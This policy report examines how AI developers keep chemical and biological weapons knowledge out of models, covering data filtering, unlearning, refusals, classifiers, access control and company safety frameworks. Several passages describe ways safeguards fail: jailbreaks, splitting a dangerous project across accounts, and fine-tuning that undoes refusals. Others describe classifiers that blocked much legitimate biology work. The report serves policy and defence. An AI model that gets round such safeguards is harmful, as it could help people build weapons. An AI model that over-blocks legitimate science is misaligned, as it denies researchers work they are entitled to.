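# Minimum standards for keeping chemical and biological weapons knowledge out of AI models

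## What is to be withheld, and where a developer can withhold it

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer chemistry and biology questions that once needed a specialist. Students, doctors and researchers get most of the benefit, but a small part of the same ability could help someone make or use a chemical or biological weapon. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, try to withhold that part, and each decides for itself what to withhold and how. Some researchers, companies and officials instead want a minimum standard that every covered developer must meet.

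David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that scientists don't yet agree on how much risk AI poses in biology, though he also said that they and policymakers are unprepared for it. Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND pointed out in the same article that nobody can run the decisive experiment, because it would mean letting someone build a bioweapon.

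### Weapons knowledge and dual use

Weapons knowledge is information or skill in a model that would materially help someone make or use a chemical or biological weapon. The word "materially" excludes facts that don't help anyone build a weapon, such as that sarin is a nerve agent or that smallpox passes from person to person. Practical skill, such as judging which published method works or finding out why an experiment failed, is harder to acquire. OpenAI draws its line roughly between the two. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes training models to give the general public high-level insight on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, while withholding step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory troubleshooting.

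Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with other sources, such as the internet. A textbook passage that anyone can find with a search engine gives little uplift by itself, but a model that can apply the passage to a failed experiment may give a lot.

Most of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it is useful both for legitimate science and for causing harm. Nerve agents and many common insecticides act on the same enzyme, so a doctor treating a poisoned farm worker needs some of the same facts as a poisoner. Early chemotherapy came out of research on mustard agents. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told The Irish Times that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make the antidote or the vaccine. A developer can therefore infer little about a person's purpose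 from the subject of their question.

A model can also work out things that no single training document contains. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, without calling specialised biology models to produce the designs. Specialised models did help to supply sequences and choose candidates for the laboratory tests. The general-purpose models' written reasoning suggested that they drew on mathematics, physics, chemistry and general biology. The proteins were benign, but a developer who wanted to remove such an ability from a model would struggle to identify the training documents that produced it.

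A detailed list of the dangerous methods to withhold would help an attacker, so the list is an information hazard, meaning information whose spread could enable harm. OpenAI held back details of its safeguards for this reason. A common standard makes the problem worse because many companies have to read it and somebody outside them has to check their compliance. A text vague enough to publish safely may be too vague to check compliance against.

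### Chemical and biological weapons

A chemical weapon is a poison that does not multiply, so the harm depends on how much of it reaches people. An attacker has to obtain precursor chemicals, many of which governments control under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and then produce and spread a large enough quantity. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained chemists, and its 1995 sarin attack on three Tokyo commuter lines killed 13 people and injured thousands, far less harm than a contagious disease can cause.

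A small release of a contagious virus can start an epidemic, because the virus copies itself in each person it infects. Materials and scale therefore limit an attacker less than they do with chemical weapons, and knowledge and laboratory skill make up more of the remaining barrier. This is not true of all biological agents. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, and toxins such as ricin come from living things but act like chemical poisons. The greater role of knowledge and skill with contagious agents is one reason developers pay attention to biology. It also suggests that a chemical standard should put more weight on withholding help with acquiring materials and producing in quantity. OpenAI and Anthropic each put the two fields under a joint heading.

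### Four points at which a developer can act

A developer can apply safeguards to a model's training data, its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned), its behaviour, or who gets to use it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, catalogued the safeguards for biology and their weaknesses.

The earliest measure is data filtering, in which the developer removes hazardous documents before training, using keyword lists or classifiers (programs that score each text for danger). If filtering works, the model has little hazardous knowledge for a clever prompt to draw out. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) gives two reasons why it may not work: a filter wide enough to catch everything dangerous also removes useful biology, and dangerous abilities can emerge from combinations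 of harmless texts. Filtering also doesn't block documents that the user pastes in or that the model finds on the web. If the developer discovers a gap after training, fixing it by filtering requires training the model again.

In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further to try to overwrite particular knowledge while leaving the rest intact. This costs much less than starting over, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, people can often reverse it with modest effort, for example by fine-tuning the model (training it a little more on a small set of new examples). The model may also infer the missing knowledge from related material that remains.

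Day to day, developers withhold dangerous knowledge mostly by controlling how their models behave. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate classifiers that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. In the Frontier Model Forum's July 2025 survey, every member's framework included refusal training and automated monitoring, but only some included data filtering.

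The two devices back each other up. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's flagship model before release and gives an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the classifiers switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, because the classifiers blocked the requests. The fault might easily have gone unnoticed if no outsider had tested the model with its classifiers off.

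Neither refusals nor classifiers remove what the model has learned. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to disregard its training, can defeat refusals, and a patient user can divide a dangerous project into innocent-looking pieces or spread it over several accounts. Classifiers protect only the traffic they run on, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) concerns a very large amount of traffic on which they did not run.

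Classifiers can also block legitimate work. Those on Anthropic's Claude Fable block most biology research tasks and pass the request to an older model, Opus 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported a further cut of about 40% with Fable 5.2. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. If so, many of the earlier blocks stopped legitimate work without adding protection.

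The remaining point is control of access, which includes identity checks, monitoring of accounts over time, and trusted access, which gives vetted users abilities that the developer withholds from the general public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms, of which Fable has extra safeguards for general use. Life-science organisations can apply for access to the current Mythos through a verification programme. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the safeguards on a model for the life sciences. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that such schemes can build on pharmaceutical companies' existing protocols for dangerous material.

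Access control is the most direct way for a developer to serve the vaccine laboratory without serving everyone. It also lets the developer notice patterns across requests that no single request reveals. However, identities can be stolen, users lose privacy, and some legitimate researchers have no institution to vouch for them. The developer also cannot determine users' intentions by vetting them. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) describes users whom Anthropic blocked for activity that could support weapons development, and scientists are the people a vetting scheme is meant to admit.

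### Open and closed weights

All this assumes a closed model, which stays on the developer's servers and is reached through an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the parameters, also called weights. Researchers value such models because they can study them closely, adapt them and keep their own data private.

Once the weights are public, the developer loses access control and can no longer suspend accounts or monitor conversations. Users can also leave off the classifiers, which are separate programs. Refusals and the effects of unlearning remain in the parameters, but fine-tuning can undo both. Data filtering holds up best, because someone who wants the missing knowledge back has to find it and teach it to the model. No developer can recall a release that turns out badly. A closed model shares a little of this weakness if its developer sells fine-tuning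 as a service, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, but the developer can still monitor and stop the customer.

### Where the leading models stand

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, finds that both models meet the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. This means they could give meaningful assistance to novices with basic relevant training. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* card applied the High label in July 2025 as a precaution, without definitive evidence. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) extended it to a whole family of models, including the cheapest. Test scores have made the label look less precautionary. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on difficult virology questions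 in SecureBio's tests, against an expert baseline of 21.6%, although answering questions is not the same as doing the laboratory work.

Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gives it the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that a model meets CB-2 if it would let a well-resourced team do without the extremely specialised expertise that a novel weapon demands. Anthropic concluded that neither Mythos 5.1 nor Mythos 5.2 would do this. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but wanted to know what result would have changed it. The Next Web reported that the novel-weapons threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers those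 that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. By Anthropic's own account, its models may significantly help threat actors but do not meet the new threshold.

So "High" at one company and "CB-1" at another are not points on a shared scale, and each company can redraw its own.

### Why one company's care may not suffice

If one model refuses a request, a person can try another. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best models refused more than 90% of high-risk biology prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% (it also answered 99% of the safe ones). Boko Haram militants have used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, partly for weapons engineering, according to University of Cambridge research cited by the Irish Times. They could easily have switched when one model refused, though their use of several models doesn't show that they did.

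Rivals can also train a second model on the outputs of a guarded one and deploy it without comparable protections, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes. OpenAI has made it harder to extract a model's hidden reasoning. In its own tests, extraction attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Rivals can still train on the model's ordinary answers.

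A careful developer pays to run classifiers and review flagged accounts. It also loses customers, such as a biologist whose harmless question it blocked, perhaps to a competitor that has no such safeguards. The developer bears all of these costs, although the public shares the benefit. A standard common to all developers would remove this competitive disadvantage and strengthen the safeguards on the weakest model, which is the one a determined attacker will look for.

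The argument is weaker when the least guarded model is also much less capable, because a frontier developer's safeguards then still deny attackers the best help available until others catch up. The best open-weight models seem to trail by months rather than years, so the delay is probably short. A uniform standard could also keep requiring today's methods after they stop being useful. The Frontier Model Forum declined to recommend an ideal combination of safeguards because the techniques are changing and nobody has measured their resilience well.

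Any minimum standard has to settle what it requires, who writes it, who checks compliance and who enforces it. It could require a method, such as filtering the training data, or a result, such as a refusal rate on a secret test. It could be written by developers, who know the systems best and would bear the costs, or by scientists or a government. Private evaluators could check compliance, or public bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), both of which already work with OpenAI. OpenAI chose to give SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before release, but a standard would have to specify what happens when a developer refuses. Enforcement is hardest against the developer with the least reason to comply, who may give the weights away from a country that never adopted the standard.

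## The case for limits set by developers and their industry body

Developers already write most of the rules on weapons knowledge. Anthropic adopted the first safety framework in September 2023, when no law required one, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published theirs, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had proposed the idea of such frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum could develop a minimum standard from them by turning what its members have in common into a shared practice. Anthropic (2026) expected from the start that its policy would encourage rivals to adopt similar ones, and hoped that these might become voluntary industry standards or inform laws.

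### What developers can do more easily than outsiders

A developer can study a model with its safeguards off before release, and see how customers try to misuse it afterwards. It also controls the model's training, so its engineers can put its rules into practice directly. Anthropic's framework called for stronger protection against chemical and biological misuse once models became capable enough, so the company built classifiers. It activated the full set of protections in May 2025. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first one, and some companies have since built similar classifiers. Anthropic is judging its own influence here, and its rivals might have done the same anyway.

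Developers can also change their rules quickly. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its framework in February 2026 and revised it four more times by 8 July. Speed matters because evidence about models goes out of date. Anthropic supported a large trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials, but the results were ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. If a legislature wrote a particular test into law, the test would also go out of date, and the legislature would probably take longer than a developer to correct it.

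Companies can tell one another things they can't safely publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes three levels of disclosure for the results of biological safety tests. The public would get the research question, the general method, the headline results and the study's limitations. A trusted network of government agencies, other developers and selected researchers would also see full threat models and detailed methods. Only people who need to act on a specific weakness in a model would learn of it, at least until the developer had fixed it or a set time, such as twelve months, had passed. A company that found a new way round its safeguards could therefore warn its rivals that such a weakness exists without giving them the method.

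This is a good argument for secrecy, but it doesn't show that companies should write the rules, because government agencies belong to the trusted network too. The tiers are only recommendations, so a member can keep an embarrassing result to itself. The public may also learn least about the most dangerous models. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that when tests show a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

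### From threat model to release decision

A safety framework starts from a threat model, a specific account of who might cause harm with an AI model and how. One example would be a small group with science degrees trying to make a known chemical agent. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves these threat models.

The developer then works out which abilities would make that threat more serious and sets a capability threshold there. Google DeepMind, for example, looks for the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a given path.

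The next step is to test the model. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, measure what it knows and can do. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from it. Uplift studies compare what people achieve with and without it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence, because one result is unlikely to be conclusive. It also suggests testing the separate obstacles an attacker faces, including acquiring materials, troubleshooting laboratory work and releasing the weapon. An attacker whom the model helps past only one obstacle may still be unable to overcome the others.

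If the model crosses the threshold, the framework prescribes safeguards. For known weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists classifiers, controlled exemptions for trusted users, red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at its High threshold, and during development for a model at Critical, the more severe of its two levels.

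Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the safeguards are good enough for development and release, using a risk report drafted by the company's experts. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the directors, of their decision. They need the approval of those two bodies only if the decision rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk. The same company thus chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the results, usually with a product waiting to launch.

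### Where three companies draw the line

The table compares the thresholds in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as METR quoted them in December 2025.

| Threshold | Who gets help | What the model makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and using, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated |
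| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Designing and using a novel weapon that could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, without recruiting a world-leading specialist | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
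| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model controls the equipment itself | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or carrying out the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale in reference scenarios | A world without generative AI |

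CB-1 and High both describe a person with some training and a known weapon, but only CB-1 sets a minimum scale of damage. A model that helps a novice make a known toxin that could kill a handful of people might therefore meet the wording of High but fall short of CB-1. OpenAI's overall framework is about severe harm, though, so the company might read High more narrowly. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the expected harm, and that threshold also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

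The last column matters because small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. If each new model made a novice 20% more likely to succeed than the previous one did, no model would look alarming beside its predecessor, yet after five models the chance of success would be about two and a half times what it was. Comparing every model with a fixed starting year would show the total increase. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as a reason for using a fixed year, but it also worries that one will become too rigid as the world changes. In its May 2025 comparison, Amazon and Meta measured against whatever else was publicly available at the time.

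Quick revision also has a drawback. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the company called this a clarification and not a substantive change. That may be accurate, but an outsider can't easily tell a clarification from a relaxation when the company making the change also has models close to the threshold.

### What the Frontier Model Forum has agreed

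In its thresholds brief, the Forum compared the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found that all six companies ask, with slight variations, whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. This agreement among competitors would give a minimum standard a starting point.

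The companies agreed on the word "significantly", but each decides for itself how much uplift is significant, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that this makes comparison between companies harder. The Forum also left open which year or tools to compare against and what combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold. Its members reached full consensus only about low-skilled attackers, although several also have thresholds for experts. Crossing the shared threshold is mainly a reason to assess the model further or add safeguards, because information alone may not be enough for an attacker, who would still need a laboratory and materials.

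The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of safeguards is similarly cautious. The Forum found little common to every member's framework beyond refusal training and automated monitoring. Only some frameworks included specially trained classifiers, on which Anthropic relies heavily, and the Forum still listed identity checks on users as experimental. The taxonomy also covered ways developers can help others, such as DNA suppliers, defend themselves.

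The Forum named no ideal combination, partly because good measurements were scarce and partly because a flat refusal alerts attackers that they have been noticed. They may then change their approach and become harder to detect, so quiet monitoring might sometimes work better. A standard that rewarded companies for refusing as often as possible could therefore make some misuse less visible.

The three documents give companies a common vocabulary and a fair account of what they don't know. None sets a requirement that a member could fail to meet. The taxonomy also acknowledges that safeguards on closed models may become obsolete once other developers train equally capable models without safeguards.

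### How the published frameworks compare

METR checked the twelve published frameworks for nine common elements. All twelve described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. This gap is serious because a carelessly tested model looks safer than it is, and everything later in the framework depends on the test.

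Twenty companies had promised, at or after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish such frameworks, so by METR's count at least eight of them had not done so. METR also recorded only whether a framework included an element, so a vague promise counted the same as a detailed one.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues tried to measure the quality of twelve frameworks using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to put a number on the risk they would accept, to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or to search systematically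 for unknown risks.

The 52% figure gives some support to self-regulation, since it means companies could improve a lot by copying one another. But even the best composite framework would miss almost half the marks.

The Frontier Model Forum agrees that a numerical limit on risk would be the most direct measure, but considers it too hard to apply reliably when estimates of likelihood and severity are so uncertain. Anthropic similarly says that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Uncertainty is a reasonable defence for not setting a limit on the probability of a biological attack, which nobody can estimate well. It is a weaker defence for not naming a stopping point or organising a search for new risks, because a company can do both without knowing that probability. A low score also measures a company's document, and the company may do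 better or worse in practice.

Anthropic's first year under its policy provides a little evidence of how such limits work in practice. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The lapses were small and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them, but the company itself found them, judged the risk minimal and loosened the rule by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It argued that rushing makes tests worse.

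### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the general promise to hold back models that lacked the required safeguards. Under the March 2025 version, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting those safeguards in place.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Second, the political climate had moved away from regulation and towards competitiveness. Third, some of the safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND had concluded that developers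 would probably need help from national security agencies to reach the highest of its five levels of security for model weights.

These reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. The total risk could then rise.

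Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For CB-1, Anthropic expects to meet both but does not guarantee it. For CB-2, the more dangerous threshold, its recommendation goes further than what it promises to do alone. Under the recommendation, a developer would have to show that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause catastrophe by stealing it, which would probably require RAND's second-highest security level. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

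Anthropic still commits to delay in a narrower set of cases. If it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. But "highly capable" refers to the automation of AI research, so a model that crossed only the CB-2 threshold would not trigger the commitment, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

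Critics regard this as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credited the company with announcing the change openly, but argued that people had relied on the old commitments and that coordination between laboratories and governments would be harder. In a second post, thezvi described the new policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, has replied that the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that ambitious goals work better.

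One of those goals was to develop an automated way of finding jailbreaks in Anthropic's chemical and biological classifiers that would match the combined results of all the outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal, by its own judgement, in October 2026, almost three months early.

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next training run from November to January, Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, it had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough. This is the best recent evidence for self-set limits, because a company newly listed on the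 stock market accepted costly delays that its written policy did not clearly require. But it covers only one company at one moment, and another chief executive could have decided differently.

Dario Amodei doesn't consider such restraint sufficient. In the essay announcing the delay, he called a full stop to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but also asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reported. Anthropic likewise concludes in its policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers. Anthropic, which wrote the first framework, now presents voluntary limits as a stopgap until a common rule exists.

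### The smaller place of chemical weapons

Developers group chemical and biological weapons under joint headings, but most of the detail concerns biology, above all pandemics. All three Forum documents cover only biology. In METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, eleven named biological weapons and nine named chemical weapons, counting Naver's phrase "biochemical weaponization" as both. Magic and G42 named only biological threats, and Cohere named neither.

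The wording of CB-2 has a similar bias. It nominally covers novel chemical weapons, but the comparison with COVID-19 sets a level of harm that a chemical weapon could hardly reach. Poison gas killed roughly 90,000 people in the First World War, whereas COVID-19 killed millions. If read strictly, the threshold might never apply to a model that could design a new nerve agent. Anthropic's jailbreak goal also covered both chemical and biological classifiers, but the reward programmes it used for the comparison had tested its biological classifiers.

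Developers can reply that they put the most effort where the most people could die. Anthropic says its framework concentrates on the most severe harms and its usage policy deals with others. The CB-1 and High thresholds also both cover known chemical weapons, so the strong safeguards they trigger should apply to chemistry as well.

The priority is defensible, but it doesn't justify assuming that safeguards and tests designed for biology work equally well for chemistry. A model's score on virology questions is weak evidence of whether it can help someone obtain precursors or produce a poison in quantity. Parts of the Forum's approach would carry over, since its list of obstacles already includes acquiring materials and releasing the weapon. A chemical version would also have to test whether a model helps someone produce enough of a known agent to cause mass casualties. The thresholds in the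 table cover this only in general words such as "catastrophic" and "severe".

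## The case for keeping weapons data away from training

Safety frameworks mostly respond to what a finished model can do. By then the model has learned the dangerous material, and the developer relies on refusals, classifiers and secure servers to contain it. Two proposals would act earlier. One would have every developer run a shared filter over its training data. The other would have laboratories keep the most dangerous new data off the open internet so that developers couldn't collect it.

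Both proposals rest on the idea that a model can't readily repeat what it never learned. Researchers disagree about how much ability a model retains when it is trained without the data, but even a partial reduction would help with open-weight models, where few other safeguards last.

### From a forum post to a research priority

*On excluding dangerous information from training*, a 2023 post on an online forum, proposed an early version of the shared filter. Developers would train a small language model to recognise hazardous documents, then remove those documents from the training data. The author expected the loss to be small because most users never need such material, and specialists who did could train narrow models of their own. Cautious developers would go first, and a standard filtering tool would then make it easy for the rest to follow. The author also thought the measure was simple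 enough to be a good first test of regulating training data.

The post's examples came from cybersecurity, and a commenter objected that a model without knowledge of attacks would write insecure code. The commenter expected a similar problem with biology and laboratory safety. The author replied that programmers need to know how to avoid common flaws, which is quite different from knowing how to exploit them. The author guessed that biology divides similarly, but admitted knowing little about it. That guess seems optimistic, because so much knowledge in biology and medicine is dual-use. It is more plausible to separate out knowledge of how to produce and spread a weapon, which few doctors need.

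In December 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* asked the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, for formal guidance on which public datasets or virus families developers should leave out of biological models. It also asked for tools to detect such data in a training set. In February 2026, Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at the centre, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that developers still had no expert-backed guidance and that some were making their best guess.

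In May 2026, researchers, developers and government institutes met in Singapore for the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. The resulting research agenda had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and listed shared filters for training data among the priorities for chemical and biological security. The contributors were listing research problems, not making policy, so they agreed only that someone should work on shared filters.

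### What a filter standard would have to specify

If a standard only required developers to "remove weapons data", two developers could remove very different documents and both claim to comply. A usable standard has to specify what counts as hazardous, which classifier developers use, how many mistakes the classifier may make, how to test it, what records to keep and which models are exempt.

Giving every developer the same classifier would be simplest. Small companies would get it ready-made, and an inspector could compare developers easily. However, any kind of document it missed would reach every model. A standard could instead set a minimum level of performance and let developers choose how to meet it, with a common classifier for those who can't build their own. This seems the better choice while the methods are still changing.

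The filter has to cover everything a model learns from, including fine-tuning examples. Other models write some of these, and examples from an unfiltered model could bring back what the filter took out.

Records would let an auditor reconstruct what the developer did. For each model, the developer could record the filter's version, its settings and how many documents it removed in each category. Storing the removed documents together would be unwise, because an attacker could find them all in one place. The developer can instead store a fingerprint of each document, which is a short code that identifies the document without containing its text. The fingerprints need protection too, since anyone who had them could compute the codes of public web pages and look for matches.

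Exemptions are necessary because some pharmaceutical companies and defence laboratories need the information that the filter removes. A developer could train its general model on filtered data, then further train a separate copy on the removed documents and offer that copy only to approved scientists. The standard would have to specify who approves them and forbid the developer from publishing the copy's weights or training the general model on the copy's answers.

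### What a 95% filter misses

In this invented example, a developer has 1 billion documents, of which 100,000 are hazardous. Its filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

The filter removes 95,000 hazardous documents and misses 5,000. It also removes 1% of the 999.9 million harmless documents, which is about 10 million. Under 1% of the 10.1 million or so documents the developer discards are hazardous, even though both error rates sound low, because there are about 10,000 harmless documents for every hazardous one.

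A filter mostly makes mistakes on text that resembles its target, so if it wrongly removed 1% of the collection, the losses would be mainly in chemistry, biology and medicine. If the collection held 20 million documents in those fields and nearly all the false alarms came from them, the filter would remove half of the scientific text available for training.

The developer could have a second, slower classifier re-examine only the flagged documents. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently.

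| | One classifier | Two classifiers in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents removed | 95,000 | 90,250 |
| Hazardous documents missed | 5,000 | 9,750 |
| Harmless documents removed | about 10 million | about 100,000 |
| Hazardous share of what the developer removes | 0.9% | 47% |

The second classifier saves nearly all the harmless documents from removal but almost doubles the number of hazardous ones that get through. A standard therefore needs to limit both kinds of error. If it set only a minimum catch rate, developers could meet it by removing harmless science too. A limit only on false alarms would let them remove very little.

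Counting documents is also a poor way to measure what the model learns. If 40 documents describe the same method and the filter has a 95% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one survives is 87%. The forum post's author thought a moderate number of misses acceptable because models at the time needed many examples to learn anything. A model that learns from fewer examples would need a stricter filter. One complete manual matters more than a hundred passing mentions, so the standard should weight the filter's errors by how much help each document gives.

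The catch rate is hard to measure because hazardous documents are rare. A random sample of 10,000 documents from this collection would contain one on average, so the tester has to gather hazardous documents on purpose. If the filter caught 190 of 200 gathered documents, it would score 95%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%. In the example, the filter could therefore miss anywhere from about 3,000 to about 9,000 hazardous documents.

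An average can also hide a serious gap. If one hazardous document in 20 were in a language other than English, a filter that caught 98% of the English ones and 40% of the others would still catch 95% overall. Chemistry and biology need separate scores for the same reason, because a filter could do well on a test made up mostly of virology while missing most documents on poisons.

### How to write the scope

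A filter standard could borrow the lists of dangerous agents that governments already keep. The Chemical Weapons Convention has three schedules of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. The United States keeps a Select Agents and Toxins List of pathogens and toxins that laboratories must register to handle. The developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, used that list to choose which sequences to remove from its training data, and also removed viral sequences. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, they also removed more than 9,000 keyword prompts associated with viruses and toxins.

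Lists are easy to apply and check, but they go out of date. Member states added the Novichok nerve agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules in 2019, a year after attackers had used one in Salisbury, England. Lists also leave out some chemicals with large civilian uses. Armies have used chlorine as a weapon, but it is on none of the schedules because industry needs it to treat water and make plastics. A list of names also can't distinguish a page on diagnosing anthrax in cattle from a page on producing it.

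The Convention's definition of a chemical weapon extends beyond the chemicals listed in its schedules. It includes any toxic chemical or precursor unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against poisons, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The definition therefore covers chlorine in an artillery shell and agents that nobody has invented yet.

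A filter can't apply that definition directly because it has only the text, whereas an inspector can check how much of a chemical a factory holds, what equipment it has and who its customers are. The same paper on how a nerve agent breaks down may be useful to both a clean-up team and an attacker.

A more practical scope would depend on what kind of help a document gives. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security defines biological data as highly sensitive if it concerns a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or that someone could modify to cause one, and also reveals something dangerous, such as how the pathogen spreads or evades immunity. A text filter could similarly set two conditions, removing a document only if it concerns a listed agent and gives practical help with obtaining, producing or releasing it. Experts could then use the Convention's definition to guide their decisions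 on unforeseen cases.

Those experts would still have to agree on which kinds of help count. Companies that sell synthetic DNA face the same problem when they check orders for dangerous sequences. According to *Beyond sequence similarity*, researchers have built several databases that could help flag genes by what they do, but they still need to agree on rules for which functions, or combinations of functions, are risky enough to flag.

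### Who could hold the list

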